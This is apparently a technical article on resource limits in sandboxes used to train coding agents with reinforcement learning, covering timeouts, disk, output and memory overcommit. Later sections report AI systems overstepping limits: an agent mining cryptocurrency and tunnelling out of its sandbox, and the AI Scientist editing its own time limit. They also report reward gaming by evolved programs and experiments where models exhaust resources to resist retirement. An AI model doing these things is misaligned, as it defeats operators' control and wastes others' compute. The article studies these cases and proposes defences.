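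A short time limit on each command interrupts long builds, while a long one wastes time on hung commands. NVIDIA settled on two minutes after measuring worse results with eight. An agent that hits the limit ten times loses 20 minutes with a two-minute limit and 80 with an eight-minute one, which may leave little of the time allowed for the whole rollout. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed 90 minutes per rollout when training a model to repair software. A rollout timeout or a limit on the number of turns also stops an agent that endlessly issues quick but pointless commands. Unlike a command timeout, a rollout timeout ends the attempt, and the training program must then assign the attempt a score.

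An idle timeout reclaims sandboxes that nobody is using. A timer that resets only on new requests may stop a sandbox in the middle of a long build, while one that counts any running process as activity can let a forgotten server keep the sandbox alive. Platforms therefore also limit a sandbox's total lifetime, so that it is removed even if the program that created it crashes. NVIDIA advises setting this limit above the length of the longest rollout. At DeepSeek, the median container lived for 17.4 minutes, but one in a hundred lived for more than three hours, and a one-hour limit would have cut off at least those.

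| Timer | Starts | Ends | Example values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | With the command | The command, and its process tree if the platform kills it | 30 seconds in *SandboxEnv*; 2 minutes at NVIDIA; none by default at Cloudflare and CoreWeave |
| Rollout | With the first action | The whole attempt | 90 minutes in Pu and colleagues |
| Idle sandbox | After the last activity | The sandbox | 300 seconds in DeepSeek's sample request |
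| Sandbox lifetime | With the sandbox | The sandbox, even if it is busy | 60 minutes in *SandboxEnv* |

A timeout can occur because the command ran too long or because the connection to the sandbox failed. UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, part of the documentation for the evaluation framework Inspect, lists three possible reasons: the command exceeded its limit, the sandbox did not respond, or the cause is unknown. Inspect's Docker sandbox can distinguish the first two because it runs one timer inside the container and another on the host that expires later.

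Retrying a command after its connection fails is risky because the original may still be running. By default, NVIDIA does not retry an agent's commands, because a second `git apply` could apply the same patch twice. Inspect's guidance is to retry at most twice, with a limit of 60 seconds per retry, and callers can turn retries off for commands that are unsafe to repeat.

### How one hung rollout delays a batch

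In synchronous training, the model's next update must wait for every rollout in the batch. Pu and colleagues' software-repair runs used 64 GPUs and had 1,024 rollouts per step (16 attempts at each of 64 tasks). If 1,023 rollouts finished within 30 minutes and one hung until the 90-minute limit, the GPUs would sit almost idle for an hour, wasting about 64 GPU-hours. Even if only one rollout in a thousand hung, independently of the others, about 64 percent of such batches would contain at least one hung rollout.

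Timeouts shorten these delays but do not remove them, because some slow rollouts are still doing useful work on hard tasks and a strict limit would cut them off. *Heddle* (2026) profiles a coding agent and finds that the time spent generating text and the time spent running tools both vary widely, with a few rollouts taking far longer than the rest.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait because it needs only finished rollouts. In *MOLT* (2026), the training program collects completed groups of attempts at the same task, so a slow tool delays only its own group. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how a rollout can continue across an update. The system pauses the model while it replaces the weights but keeps the agent's session open, and the updated model continues where the old one stopped. A command that is still running therefore does not delay the update.

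The savings can be large. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), across 40 matched steps of training on machine-learning tasks, a step took an average of 97.0 minutes with synchronous rollouts and 50.8 without. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports a similar speedup of about two, even though rollouts and updates shared the same GPUs. These figures cover every kind of slow rollout, so they don't isolate the time lost to hung commands. *Part II* (2025), which presents the training system ROLL Flash, finds in simulations that the gain grows as the environment's response times vary more.

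The drawback is that some rollouts come from an older version of the model than the one being updated. *WAR* (2026) gives this as the reason many systems remain synchronous. An experiment by Pu and colleagues suggests that the effect could be serious. When they split each batch into two successive updates, so that the second used slightly outdated rollouts, the success rate on a benchmark of everyday app tasks fell from 79.5 to 62.1 percent. But the split also doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each one, and they do not attribute the drop to outdated rollouts alone. *MOLT* limits how far rollouts can fall behind and corrects for the difference using the probabilities that the older model assigned to its actions.

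Asynchronous collection could also fill the training data with tasks that finish or fail quickly. *Frontis-MA1* checked for this in two runs and found that every task's count stayed within two steps of the median. That result may not carry over to a system where certain tasks regularly hang. Asynchronous training still needs timeouts, because a rollout that never ends occupies its sandbox forever, and the finished attempts in its group become more outdated while they wait.

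### GPU time

Agents that write GPU code can tie up a GPU with the same kinds of mistakes, and Linux has fewer ways to contain them. Cgroups can limit device memory, including GPU memory where the driver supports it, but they can't limit GPU computing time the way `cpu.max` limits CPU time. Platforms therefore control who may use which GPU.

DeepSeek's function-call containers can run GPU programs in two modes. In shared mode, several containers use the same GPU, which suits light work and checking whether a program gives the right answer. In exclusive mode, one container reserves a GPU for as long as it exists. Tasks that reward fast code need exclusive mode, because another program on the same GPU would distort the timing. However, a hung program in exclusive mode blocks other containers from using the GPU until a timeout removes it, whereas in shared mode it would compete with the other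 programs on that GPU.

Partitioning a GPU reduces how much hardware one program can block. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU into isolated instances, and DeepSeek gives each benchmark exclusive use of one, so several benchmarks can run on the same physical GPU. DeepSeek also compiles programs on CPUs first, so a slow or endless compilation never occupies a GPU. The compiled programs then run in a pool of Python processes that have already loaded the necessary libraries, which saves start-up time on the GPU.

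## Disk and output: files, logs and images that fill the storage

A timeout can end a hung command and free the processor, but the files the command wrote stay on the disk. Agents leave behind installed packages, build products and logs, and the research agent AI Scientist saved a checkpoint for every training update. The platform uses the same disks to store the images that sandboxes start from and, often, the output of commands.

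### Where an agent's writes go

The disk inside an agent's container appears to be one ordinary disk, but Linux assembles it from several layers using a feature called overlayfs. As Huang and colleagues describe, DeepSeek puts the base image with the operating system at the bottom, the task's repository above it, and tools such as the harness on top. These layers are read-only, so many sandboxes can share one copy. Each sandbox also has its own writable layer, which starts empty and stores everything the agent creates or changes.

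Changing one line of a 2 GB file in the image can use another 2 GB of disk space, because overlayfs normally copies the whole file into the writable layer first. An agent can't free space by deleting files from the image, because overlayfs only marks them as hidden.

The writable layer usually sits on the host's local disk. DeepSeek has a large shared storage system, but it handles small random writes poorly, and sandboxes produce many of those. Kubernetes' *KEP-361*, the design document for its storage limits, points out that the sandboxes on a host share the disk's space but not its data, so an agent can use up disk space that other sandboxes need even though it can't read their files. DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers on one machine. If that machine had 5.8 TB of local storage, as the container hosts in DeepSeek's test cluster do, each container would have about 1.8 GB.

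Once the disk is full, writes fail with the message "No space left on device". The program that is writing receives an error it can handle, unlike a process that the kernel kills for lack of memory. But every sandbox that shares the disk gets the same error, including those that have written almost nothing.

### Running out of file entries

A file system can also run out of inodes, the records it keeps for each file and directory, and refuse new files while most of its space is free. Some file systems fix the number of inodes at creation. By default, the common Linux file system ext4 has one inode for every 16 KiB of disk, or about 6.1 million on a 100 GB disk. Files of 4 KiB each would use up all of them after 25 GB. Package installs are a likely cause, since one JavaScript project can bring in tens of thousands of small files. The error message is the same as for a full disk, but `df` shows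 plenty of free space, so an agent has to run `df -i` to see the problem.

Kubernetes monitors inodes separately from bytes and, by default, intervenes when less than 5 percent of a host's inodes are free, according to its *Node-pressure Eviction* page. A sandbox cannot reserve inodes, so Kubernetes selects sandboxes for removal by priority. An inode limit for each sandbox has to be set outside Kubernetes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), which trains agents to keep notes in files during long tasks, uses sandboxes with fixed limits on the number of files, writable bytes and output size.

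### Files that use memory

Files in tmpfs count towards a sandbox's memory limit. Common examples are files in `/dev/shm`, which programs use to share data, and in temporary folders that operators keep in memory for speed. According to Kubernetes' *Local ephemeral storage*, memory-backed volumes don't count towards a sandbox's disk use, so a disk quota can't prevent a large file in one from causing an out-of-memory kill.

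If the size of such a folder is capped, a program that fills it gets an ordinary write error instead of being killed. Yan and colleagues graded the reference solutions to 500 coding tasks under varying conditions, including 64 MiB and 1 GiB of shared memory. The verdicts on 15 tasks depended on the conditions, but none changed because of the shared memory size. Agents' solutions and experiments may need more shared memory than the reference solutions do.

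Heavy disk use can also look like a memory shortage. Linux keeps recently used file data in memory, and Kubernetes counts the most active part of this data as unavailable memory, although the kernel could often free it. So a sandbox that reads and writes a lot of data can cause Kubernetes to evict sandboxes from a host that still has usable memory.

### Disk quotas

In Kubernetes, an operator can set a storage limit for each sandbox that covers its writable layer, logs and scratch folders on disk. If a sandbox exceeds the limit, Kubernetes evicts it instead of refusing the write. This ends the rollout, so the agent can't delete files and continue.

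This enforcement is also slow. Kubernetes scans the folders at intervals, and by default it compares usage with its eviction thresholds every ten seconds. In that time, a command that writes 500 MB per second adds 5 GB. The scan also misses deleted files that are still open, because they no longer appear in the folder. If the agent deletes a 20 GB log that a test server still has open, the space stays occupied until the server closes the file or exits.

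Project quotas, a kernel feature that counts disk blocks as files take them up, also count such deleted files. Kubernetes can use them only to measure usage, and that option is off by default. The file systems XFS and ext4 can enforce them as hard limits, and Docker can set one on a container's writable layer if the layer is on XFS. A microVM with a fixed-size virtual disk has a similar hard limit. For training, refusing the write is usually better than eviction because the rollout survives and the agent sees what went wrong.

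Kubernetes also protects the host as a whole by freeing disk space, by default when less than 10 percent of the main file system or 15 percent of the image file system is free. It first removes dead containers and unused images, then evicts sandboxes if that isn't enough. One agent's runaway file can therefore make the host delete cached images that later sandboxes need. Operators can also easily disable these defaults by accident. If they change a single threshold, such as the one for memory, Kubernetes sets all the others to zero unless a separate option is set to keep them.

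NVIDIA's settings for coding tasks reserve all 30 GiB of a sandbox's disk limit, but only 512 MiB of its 16 GiB memory limit. Reserving the full disk limit is cautious, but it restricts how many sandboxes fit on a host. A machine with 3.4 TB of local storage could hold about 105. At 30 GiB each, the 800 microVMs that DeepSeek has run on one machine would need about 26 TB.

### The `yes` case and the output recorder

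Output can fill a disk even if the agent never creates a file. On DeepSeek's platform, for example, an agent ran `yes`, a command that prints endlessly and is meant to answer prompts automatically, such as an installer's request for confirmation. A program called chronus runs the agent's shell sessions on that platform and records what commands print, so that the training side can fetch the output later. It kept recording the output of `yes`, and the stored text reached tens of gigabytes.

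Harnesses commonly shorten long output before the model reads it to save context, but the recorder may already have stored the full output by then. The recorder therefore needs its own limit, in addition to the sandbox's disk quota. The access controls that Huang and colleagues describe after this incident restrict files, sockets and network traffic, but do not cap output.

Amazon's sandbox daemon had a similar weakness, except that the output filled memory. When Yan and colleagues ran a command with endless output under an older version, the daemon reached a 2 GiB memory limit and died after 9.63 seconds. A corrected version keeps only a limited amount of output but still reads and discards the rest. It had read 5,264 MiB when the command reached its normal 20-second timeout.

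The daemon has to keep reading after it reaches its limit because a command's output passes through a pipe with a small buffer, typically 64 KiB. If the daemon stopped reading, the buffer would fill and the command would freeze, so a correct test suite that printed a lot would hang until its timeout.

A timeout alone is a weak guard against such output. At the rate in Amazon's test, about 263 MiB per second, a command could print about 31 GiB within the two-minute limit that NVIDIA recommends. An output cap does not help if the agent runs `yes > out.txt`, because the text goes straight into a file in the writable layer, where only a disk quota stops it.

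Log rotation limits the disk space taken up by what a container's main process prints. The platform starts a new log file when the current one reaches a set size, and deletes the oldest. By default, Kubernetes allows each container five files of 10 MiB. If a daemon captures the output of the agent's commands separately, as chronus does, it has to rotate or cap its own records.

Shortening text can lose data if a tool treats the shortened version as the whole file. An early version of Amazon's file tool read at most 2,000 lines, and when it saved an edit, it wrote back only what it had read. In tests that reproduced the fault, 408 edits deleted 655,315 lines in total. The current editor reads the complete file and checks its length and a checksum before writing, even if the model sees only part of the text. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes adding truncated text and noisy logs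 to some training tasks to prepare the model for incomplete output.

### How images filled KAT-Coder's disks

The same team had a more serious problem with its container images. Training required many large images at once, and at peak times they filled about 95 percent of the disk space on the sandbox hosts. The platform's clean-up ran almost continuously. Sandboxes sometimes started and ran so slowly that they timed out, which made about 6 to 7 percent of all rollouts invalid.

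Common clean-up settings may explain why the process hardly ever stopped. By default, OKD, a version of Kubernetes, starts deleting unused images when a disk is 85 percent full and tries to bring usage down to 80 percent. It can't reach that target if running sandboxes need most of the images, or if new images arrive as fast as it deletes old ones. Deleting an image that a later task needs also causes another download.

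The team redesigned the clean-up to remove images as soon as later training steps were unlikely to need them. Disk use settled at about 60 percent, sandboxes started faster, and timeouts invalidated fewer than 1 percent of rollouts.

The platform filled these disks, not the agents, so training the agents to write less would not have helped. Quotas on the sandboxes' writable layers would not have helped either, because they don't count the read-only layers, where the images are stored.

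The team first blamed the learning algorithm for slow progress and training crashes, and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit of a sample of early rollouts then found that about 16 percent contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Full disks were one of the causes. In a separate fault, environment variables overrode system settings, which caused wrong test results and therefore wrong rewards on 6 to 7 percent of samples. In the most severe cases, a single fault left about 40 successive steps with empty output.

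After the repairs, the overall rate of sandbox errors fell below 2 percent, and training collapses became about ten times rarer. The team made several repairs at once, so these figures don't show how much the image clean-up contributed to stable training. The drop in timeouts is easier to attribute to the clean-up, since the team measured disk use and timeouts together.

Amazon had a smaller problem of the same kind. Its hosts keep images on fast local drives to avoid filling the system disk, but the drives once failed to assemble at start-up and the image store fell back to the system disk. The hosts must now assemble the drives before the container software starts.

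### Loading images on demand

A platform can avoid much of this by not storing complete images on the hosts. In DeepSeek's samples, images for five programming languages averaged between 4.1 and 12.1 GB, but running sandboxes read only 4 to 13 percent of the data. The images and other environment files in use during one week totaled more than 130 TB, far more than one host can store. A typical container image served only three sandboxes within a job, so a copy on a local disk was unlikely to be reused.

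Huang and colleagues convert container images in advance to EROFS, a compressed read-only file system that allows any part of a file to be read without unpacking the rest. The host stores the metadata, such as file names and locations, while the contents stay on shared storage. When a program first reads part of a file, the kernel fetches that part and some adjacent data, because the shared storage works best with large reads.

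They tested this by starting 8,192 containers on ten machines in three ways.

| Method | Time to finish all tasks | Data written per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Loading on demand | About 35 minutes | About 700 GB |
| Downloading complete images first | Over 60 minutes | Over 1,600 GB |
| Complete images already on the machines | About 35 minutes | About 600 GB |

Loading on demand reduced disk writes by about 57 percent compared with full downloads. The last row suggests that about 600 GB of the writes, or roughly 730 MB per container, were unrelated to fetching images. Loading on demand therefore removed around nine tenths of the image-related writes but did not reduce the agents' own writes. The test did not measure how full the disks were at the end.

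Packing repositories and tools into compressed archives increases disk writes, because every sandbox unpacks its own copy into its writable layer. In another DeepSeek test, using archives caused about 5.5 times as many disk writes as mounting shared layers, and the run took 79 minutes instead of 45.

On-demand loading can cause new faults. NVIDIA reports that when many sandboxes start at once, one may fail to find a file that the image contains. The sandbox caches the failed lookup, so an immediate retry fails too. NVIDIA advises waiting at least 60 seconds before retrying and replacing the sandbox if the retry fails. An agent that doesn't know this could conclude that the task's repository is gone and try to rebuild it.

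Amazon decided against on-demand loading because it requires additional software on every host. Its training runs also have less need of it, since each used only 24 to 88 task images, and in one set of runs about 80 percent of repeat requests for an image came within ten seconds of the previous one. At about 1.3 GB each when compressed, 88 images come to roughly 110 GB, which fits easily on a large local disk. But caching doesn't speed up the first download. Among recorded gradings with larger images, the median time to create a sandbox was 17.4 seconds when the host had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had it.

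*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) does not use container images. Compared with image-based methods, it reduced storage from 295 GB to 13.5 GB for the coding task collection SWE-smith and from 605 GB to 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified. Its environments took about 24 seconds to prepare instead of 89, and agents trained in them performed comparably. Preparation time in this setup depends mostly on how fast the disk can handle the files.

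### Deleting files after each rollout

Once a rollout has ended and the training program has extracted the agent's changes, the platform can delete the whole writable layer. Deleting the layer is more reliable than searching for individual files, but it happens only if the platform removes the sandbox. In a stress test at Amazon, many callers gave up while their sandboxes were still starting, and the abandoned sandboxes stayed until Kubernetes removed them when the job ended. Shortly before this cleanup, there were at least 4,181 more sandboxes than the agents could use. NVIDIA gives every run an identifier so that operators can find and delete what an interrupted run left behind, and sets a maximum lifetime in case nobody does.

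Reusing a sandbox makes deletion harder. Amazon can reuse a grading sandbox up to eight times after its first use. The usual commands for restoring a repository, `git reset` and `git clean`, don't affect files elsewhere in the sandbox. The daemon therefore also compares temporary folders, installed packages and running processes with a record of their original state. By default, this check skips shared memory, where a leftover file could survive into the next grading and keep using memory.

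Leftover files can also outlive the sandbox in a saved image. DeepSeek lets agents build new task environments by working in a sandbox and saving its disk as a snapshot. Before saving, the platform removes residual data from the writable layer, mainly to keep reference answers from the agents that later attempt the task. Any build files it missed would be on the starting disk of every sandbox created from that snapshot.

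## When taking resources serves the agent's goal

An agent gains nothing from a forgotten build file or an endless loop, but in a few cases using up resources won a contest or gave a program more time than its limit allowed. Training that selects for success can make such behaviour more common. The oldest case has a clear mechanism but involved no language model, and the best-known recent one, the cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba, was reported with very little technical detail.

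### Moves that exhausted the opponents' memory

In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry that chose its moves with an evolved neural network. Digital evolution randomly varies a population of programs, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the best. This network could select squares extremely far from the rest of the game. Opening with such a move won many games, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

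A program that stores each square as one byte needs 10 GB for a board of 100,000 by 100,000 squares, while one that stores only a list of the occupied squares needs a few bytes for the same move.

The network's only input was the position on the board, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. It didn't need that information, because distant moves won and evolution kept the networks that made them. Reinforcement learning with a reward for winning could likewise make such moves more likely.

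Lehman and colleagues also describe two cases involving GenProg, a system that uses evolution to repair faulty programs. In one, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave perfect marks to it and every other candidate. In the other, researchers limited processor use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping process uses no processor time.

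### The AI Scientist's time limit

The Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia built The AI Scientist, a system that uses existing language models to propose machine-learning experiments, edit the code, run it and write a paper about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports three kinds of resource problem. A script that kept restarting itself created more and more Python processes until somebody intervened. Saving a copy of the model being trained after every update took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the limit was two hours and that one edit changed it to four.

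Only the longer time limit could have helped with the task, by letting a slow experiment finish. The extra copies improved nothing, and the script that restarted itself crashed. Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist*, nevertheless presents the restart as an attempt to increase the system's "chance of success". It is at least as likely that the model misunderstood its prompt. The prompt in the released code includes a statement that a certain command will run the model's script after each change, and a model could read this as a request to put the command into the script.

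The edit to the time limit was also less of an escape than it sounds. The limit appears to have been in the experiment code, which the system was supposed to change, and none of the three accounts mentions an instruction to leave it alone. Dharna and colleagues describe a controlled sandbox, but the original paper describes the sandboxing as minimal.

Neither the tournament nor the AI Scientist involved reinforcement learning of a language model. The AI Scientist's models did not learn from its experiments, so successfully extending a time limit did not make them more likely to do it again. In a training loop, a longer limit could let a slow experiment finish and earn a reward, and the update would then make the model more likely to repeat the edit to the limit, along with the rest of the attempt.

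### The mining at Alibaba

The ROME case did occur during reinforcement learning, according to *Let It Flow*. The first sign came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than the training metrics, when it reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. These included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital currency by doing large amounts of calculation. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. But the violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs, always during rollouts in which the agent was using tools. The logs showed the model making the tool calls that led to the traffic.

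The matching times and the logs are fairly good evidence that the agent's tool calls started the activity. The paper doesn't give the number of GPUs, the duration, the currency, the amount mined or the account that received it. Its description of the incident also omits the commands, the tasks and the rollouts' scores.

It is even uncertain which model did the mining. The paper describes the incident in a section on preparing training data, and some of ROME's data came from stronger models, including Claude and Qwen3-Coder, working in sandboxes. A commenter on the forum post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* therefore suggested that one of those models was responsible. ROME itself is more likely, because the paper refers to reinforcement learning traces and training servers.

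It is also unclear how the traffic got out. The paper describes a sandbox platform that restricts each sandbox's network access and controls outbound connections, but it doesn't say whether these controls were active at the time.

### Press claims that go beyond the paper

The story spread in March 2026, about two months after the paper appeared, and several reports added details that the paper does not support. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) calls the mining a "side hustle". The paper describes commands that sent traffic out of the sandbox and opened a connection to an outside machine, but not a model that copied itself elsewhere or kept any earnings.

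Other reports gave the agent a motive for mining cryptocurrency. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) says the agent apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to achieve a high score. The paper reports no such decision and no link between mining and reward, and it says the tasks did not require the behaviour. Live Science also says the behaviour did not appear during training, although the firewall alerts came from training servers during training runs.

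Heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the researchers ruled out prompt injection (instructions planted in material the agent reads) and any other manipulation. The paper says only that the task prompts did not ask for mining or a network tunnel, which does not rule out an instruction planted in a downloaded file.

The paper's phrase "instrumental side effects" added to the confusion. In AI safety, an instrumental act is a means to a further goal, whereas a side effect serves no goal, and the paper does not explain which it means.

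### Why an agent might mine

Mining may have increased the reward, even if it contributed nothing to the task. When a rollout succeeds, training can strengthen irrelevant actions along with the useful ones, and *Let It Flow* warns that faulty tests sometimes reward bad solutions. The team could check this by comparing the scores of rollouts that included mining with other attempts at the same tasks, and by counting mining attempts after each update. If training was reinforcing the behaviour, its frequency should have risen. The paper mentions only irregular recurrence, but without counts this is weak evidence against reinforcement.

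The agent may instead have been repeating command patterns from its training data. ROME's data drew on about a million GitHub repositories and on terminal sessions from developer forums, some of them about system administration. Administrators normally use network tunnels, and instructions for mining are easy to find online. Live Science also raises training data as a possible source. Researchers could test this explanation by running the model from before reinforcement learning many times on the same tasks. If it mined about as often, reinforcement learning did not create the behaviour. The explanation would also be supported if the earnings went to an account number copied from a public script, because the agent could not have spent the money.

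A later message on X, attributed to Alibaba and quoted in the forum post's comments, suggests that the task itself prompted the mining. The model was reportedly investigating abnormal processor use on a server when it departed from its instructions and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. This would explain the choice of mining, since hidden miners are a common cause of unexplained processor use. The message fits less well with the paper's account of real GPU use and repeated violations over several runs. The task prompts would show whether it is right.

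An outside attacker could also have been responsible. In a discussion started by the LessWrong user sfv, a commenter suggested that the agent had installed a malicious software package. The commenter argued that a tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an intruder who wanted to explore the system. The logs do not rule this out, because installing a package is also a tool call. Checking what the installed packages contained and who owned the receiving account could settle the question.

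The broadest explanation is that the agent has a general tendency to acquire resources. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that powerful AI systems will seek things like money and influence because these help with almost any goal. An agent with this tendency should take more resources when they would help with its task than when they would not, and should later use what it took. Researchers could test the first prediction by giving the agent the same tools in tasks where extra computing power helps and in tasks where it doesn't. They would need records of what happened to the earnings to test the second.

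A general tendency to take resources is the least supported of these explanations, and it would need the most evidence. Nobody has reported that the agent used the proceeds, and the diverted GPUs did not help with the tasks. Repeated command patterns or a misjudged security exercise would require fewer assumptions, but the published evidence does not rule out the other explanations.

### Experiments that supplied a motive

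Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, tested whether models would sabotage their own training environment if the prompt gave them a reason. They trained eight small open models (4 to 14 billion parameters) on ordinary programming problems. A program ran each answer and rewarded it for passing tests. They added a system prompt, a background text that accompanies every problem, and checked whether the model put harmful code into its answers. They wrote 108 of these at three levels of explicitness.

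Three of the ten kinds of harm they looked for were forms of resource exhaustion: overloading the processor or GPU, filling the disk, and using up memory. The table averages these three for each model and shows the lowest and highest results.

| What the system prompt contained | Runs with resource exhaustion, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| An explicit request for harmful action | 44 to 100 percent |
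| A hint at a method | 11 to 96 percent |
| Only background that supplied a motive | 11 to 82 percent |

One example hint said that the company planned to retire the model and that increasing memory use might disrupt the training of rival models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved the programming problem and then added a list of one billion random numbers, which would take about 32 GB in standard Python. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score at every level. The two Qwen models that reasoned at length before answering scored lowest at the background level, apparently because they focused on the programming problem and ignored the system prompt.

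The percentages count training runs with at least one harmful answer, not how often a model misbehaved. Each run lasted up to 20 steps and could include hundreds of answers. The resource scores rest on only nine prompts per level. The researchers judged memory and processor overload from the code rather than by measuring actual exhaustion. They searched for suspicious operations, such as very large arrays, and asked GPT-4.1 whether the comments or logic indicated intent. This helps separate sabotage from inefficient code, but it can miss sabotage that isn't described in a comment.

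In a further test, the two reasoning Qwen models worked as agents with a shell and found the same background text in a file. Their resource scores at the background level rose from 11 percent to 67 and 61 percent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily influenced by what they find in their environment. The instructions also told the agents to consider all the information they found, and the file was named `important_msg.txt`, both of which may have contributed to the rise.

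The researchers also moved the motive from the prompt into documents on which they trained Llama beforehand. When 10 percent of the 100 documents contained the motive, Llama showed no harmful behaviour in ten repetitions of each of the four scenarios, which included deliberate overuse of memory and computing power. At higher proportions, it behaved harmfully in every repetition of three scenarios when the documents resembled ordinary text such as company news. A model can therefore bring a motive with it from earlier training, but in this test that required more than 10 percent of the documents to contain it.

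Reinforcement learning sometimes reduced the behaviour. In a 60-step run with a prompt that asked the model to leak data, a reward for correct code alone quickly reduced the share of harmful answers to a low level. The model often wrote only the harmful code and failed the programming problem, so training discouraged the harmful code. A more capable model could do both and keep its reward. The harmful share rose when the researchers added a reward for following instructions. The scoring rules help explain this, because they gave 7 points for carrying out the harmful instruction without solving the problem and only 4 for solving the problem without the harm.

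These experiments show that small models will exhaust resources when a prompt requests it or supplies a motive, and that a badly chosen reward can strengthen this tendency. They provide little evidence about the ROME case, in which no prompt is known to have supplied a motive. Zhang, Lu and colleagues expect such behaviour to occur only sporadically under current practice.

### Removing the opportunity and the reward

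An operator can prevent most cryptocurrency mining without knowing why an agent would try it. The simplest measure is to give sandboxes no GPU unless the task needs one. On DeepSeek's CPU machines, for example, a miner could use only the sandbox's processor quota.

Sandboxes also need limits on outbound connections. An allowlist names the destinations that a sandbox may contact, and the network blocks everything else. A mining program normally has to exchange work and results with an outside server, so without a connection it earns nothing, though it can still waste processor time until a timeout stops it. The allowlist also blocks tunnels to unknown machines. Agents often need to download packages, and the operator can provide these from an internal copy of the package collection. That copy could still contain a malicious package, but the allowlist would stop the package from contacting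 its author.

Some common setups lack these protections. Zhang, Lu and colleagues note that SandboxFusion, an open-source sandbox, allows network access by default, and that several open-source training projects use no sandbox at all. *The AI Scientist*, which reports incidents of its own, recommends containers, storage limits, and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search service for research papers.

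Alibaba's team also built training tasks with hidden opportunities for unsafe actions, such as editing protected system files to finish a job faster, and paired them with examples of safe solutions. This training may make violations rarer, but the network and GPU restrictions are still needed to stop the rest.

Access restrictions do not help when the reward favours breaking something. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores them. One program found where the evaluator kept the correct answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match. The evaluator should therefore run the program in a separate sandbox, receive only its output, and compare it with the correct answer somewhere the program can't reach. Testing an agent's patch in a fresh sandbox, as Amazon does, removes processes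 left over from the rollout, but the patched code still runs during the tests, so the correct answers should stay outside that sandbox too.

The evaluator also has to treat a missing answer file as an error. Otherwise, deleting the file earns full marks, as it did with GenProg. A program the agent cannot edit should enforce the time limits, which should cover clock time as well as processor time so that they also stop a program that sleeps.

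Games need a rule for how to score a game when an opponent runs out of memory. If the crash counts as a win, training can reward moves that cause it. If the game is declared void, a losing agent can still avoid defeat by crashing its opponent. In the tic-tac-toe tournament, limiting how far a move could be from the existing pieces would have removed both incentives.

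## Many sandboxes on one machine: overcommit, admission and isolation

A sandbox on a training host can use up memory that its neighbours need, because platforms usually overcommit their hosts. This means that the limits of the sandboxes on a host add up to more than the host has. Overcommitting is much cheaper than reserving every sandbox's maximum, and it works as long as few sandboxes need their maximum at the same time.

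### Why operators overcommit

A sandbox does little while the model generates its next action. In a week of production data from DeepSeek's platform, Huang and colleagues found that about 90 percent of containers and microVMs used no more than 5 percent of their requested processor capacity on average. For a sandbox that requests four cores, that is at most a fifth of one core. On a sampled day, one machine ran up to 1,048 containers at once. If each had the four-core limit in DeepSeek's sample request, their limits would total 4,192 cores, while the platform's machines average fewer than 200 cores each.

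Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, calculated what this saves. Their training run at the cloud company Snowflake used up to 252 sandboxes for about 70 hours. Renting eight machines for the sandboxes to share would have cost $1,709. Reserving every sandbox's full limits throughout would have cost between $3,524 and $14,718, depending on which of seven commercial services they used. Those services would have guaranteed that capacity, whereas the eight shared machines could have supplied only about a quarter of it at once. In the actual run, the sandboxes added almost nothing to the cost because they used spare processors and memory on the machine whose GPUs trained the model.

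Memory is harder to share than processor time because an idle sandbox keeps what it has allocated. MicroVMs also waste memory because the host and each microVM may cache the same image data separately, and because memory freed inside a microVM doesn't automatically return to the host. Letting microVMs share one cached copy reduced peak memory use by 40.2 percent in a test at DeepSeek. Evicting unused file data and returning free memory to the host barely changed the peak, but it reduced memory use over the whole run by 21.2 percent. DeepSeek also pauses sandboxes when their training job loses its GPUs to another job. It moves the memory of paused containers to swap and saves paused microVMs as snapshots.

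### Requests and limits

In Kubernetes, each sandbox has a request and a limit for each resource. The request is the amount the scheduler sets aside when it chooses a host, and the limit is the most the sandbox may use. The scheduler adds up the requests on each host and ignores the limits. A memory request counts toward this total but doesn't reserve any physical memory.

NVIDIA recommends small resource requests, so that many sandboxes fit on a host, and much larger limits, so that heavy builds can finish. Its coding sandboxes request half a processor and 512 MiB of memory but may use up to four processors and 16 GiB. Their median memory use is about 1 to 2 GB, with occasional peaks of 7 to 16 GB during builds and tests.

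Users can easily undo this arrangement by accident. If they set only the limits, NVIDIA's server uses the same numbers as requests. A sandbox that requests four processors and 32 GiB takes the processor share of eight standard sandboxes and the memory share of 64. NVIDIA estimates that it takes up as much room overall as about 30. The scheduler then treats the cluster as full even if most of the memory is idle, and other users' new sandboxes wait in a queue until their creation times out. With NVIDIA's settings, each attempt can wait 20 minutes, and retrying only adds another wait.

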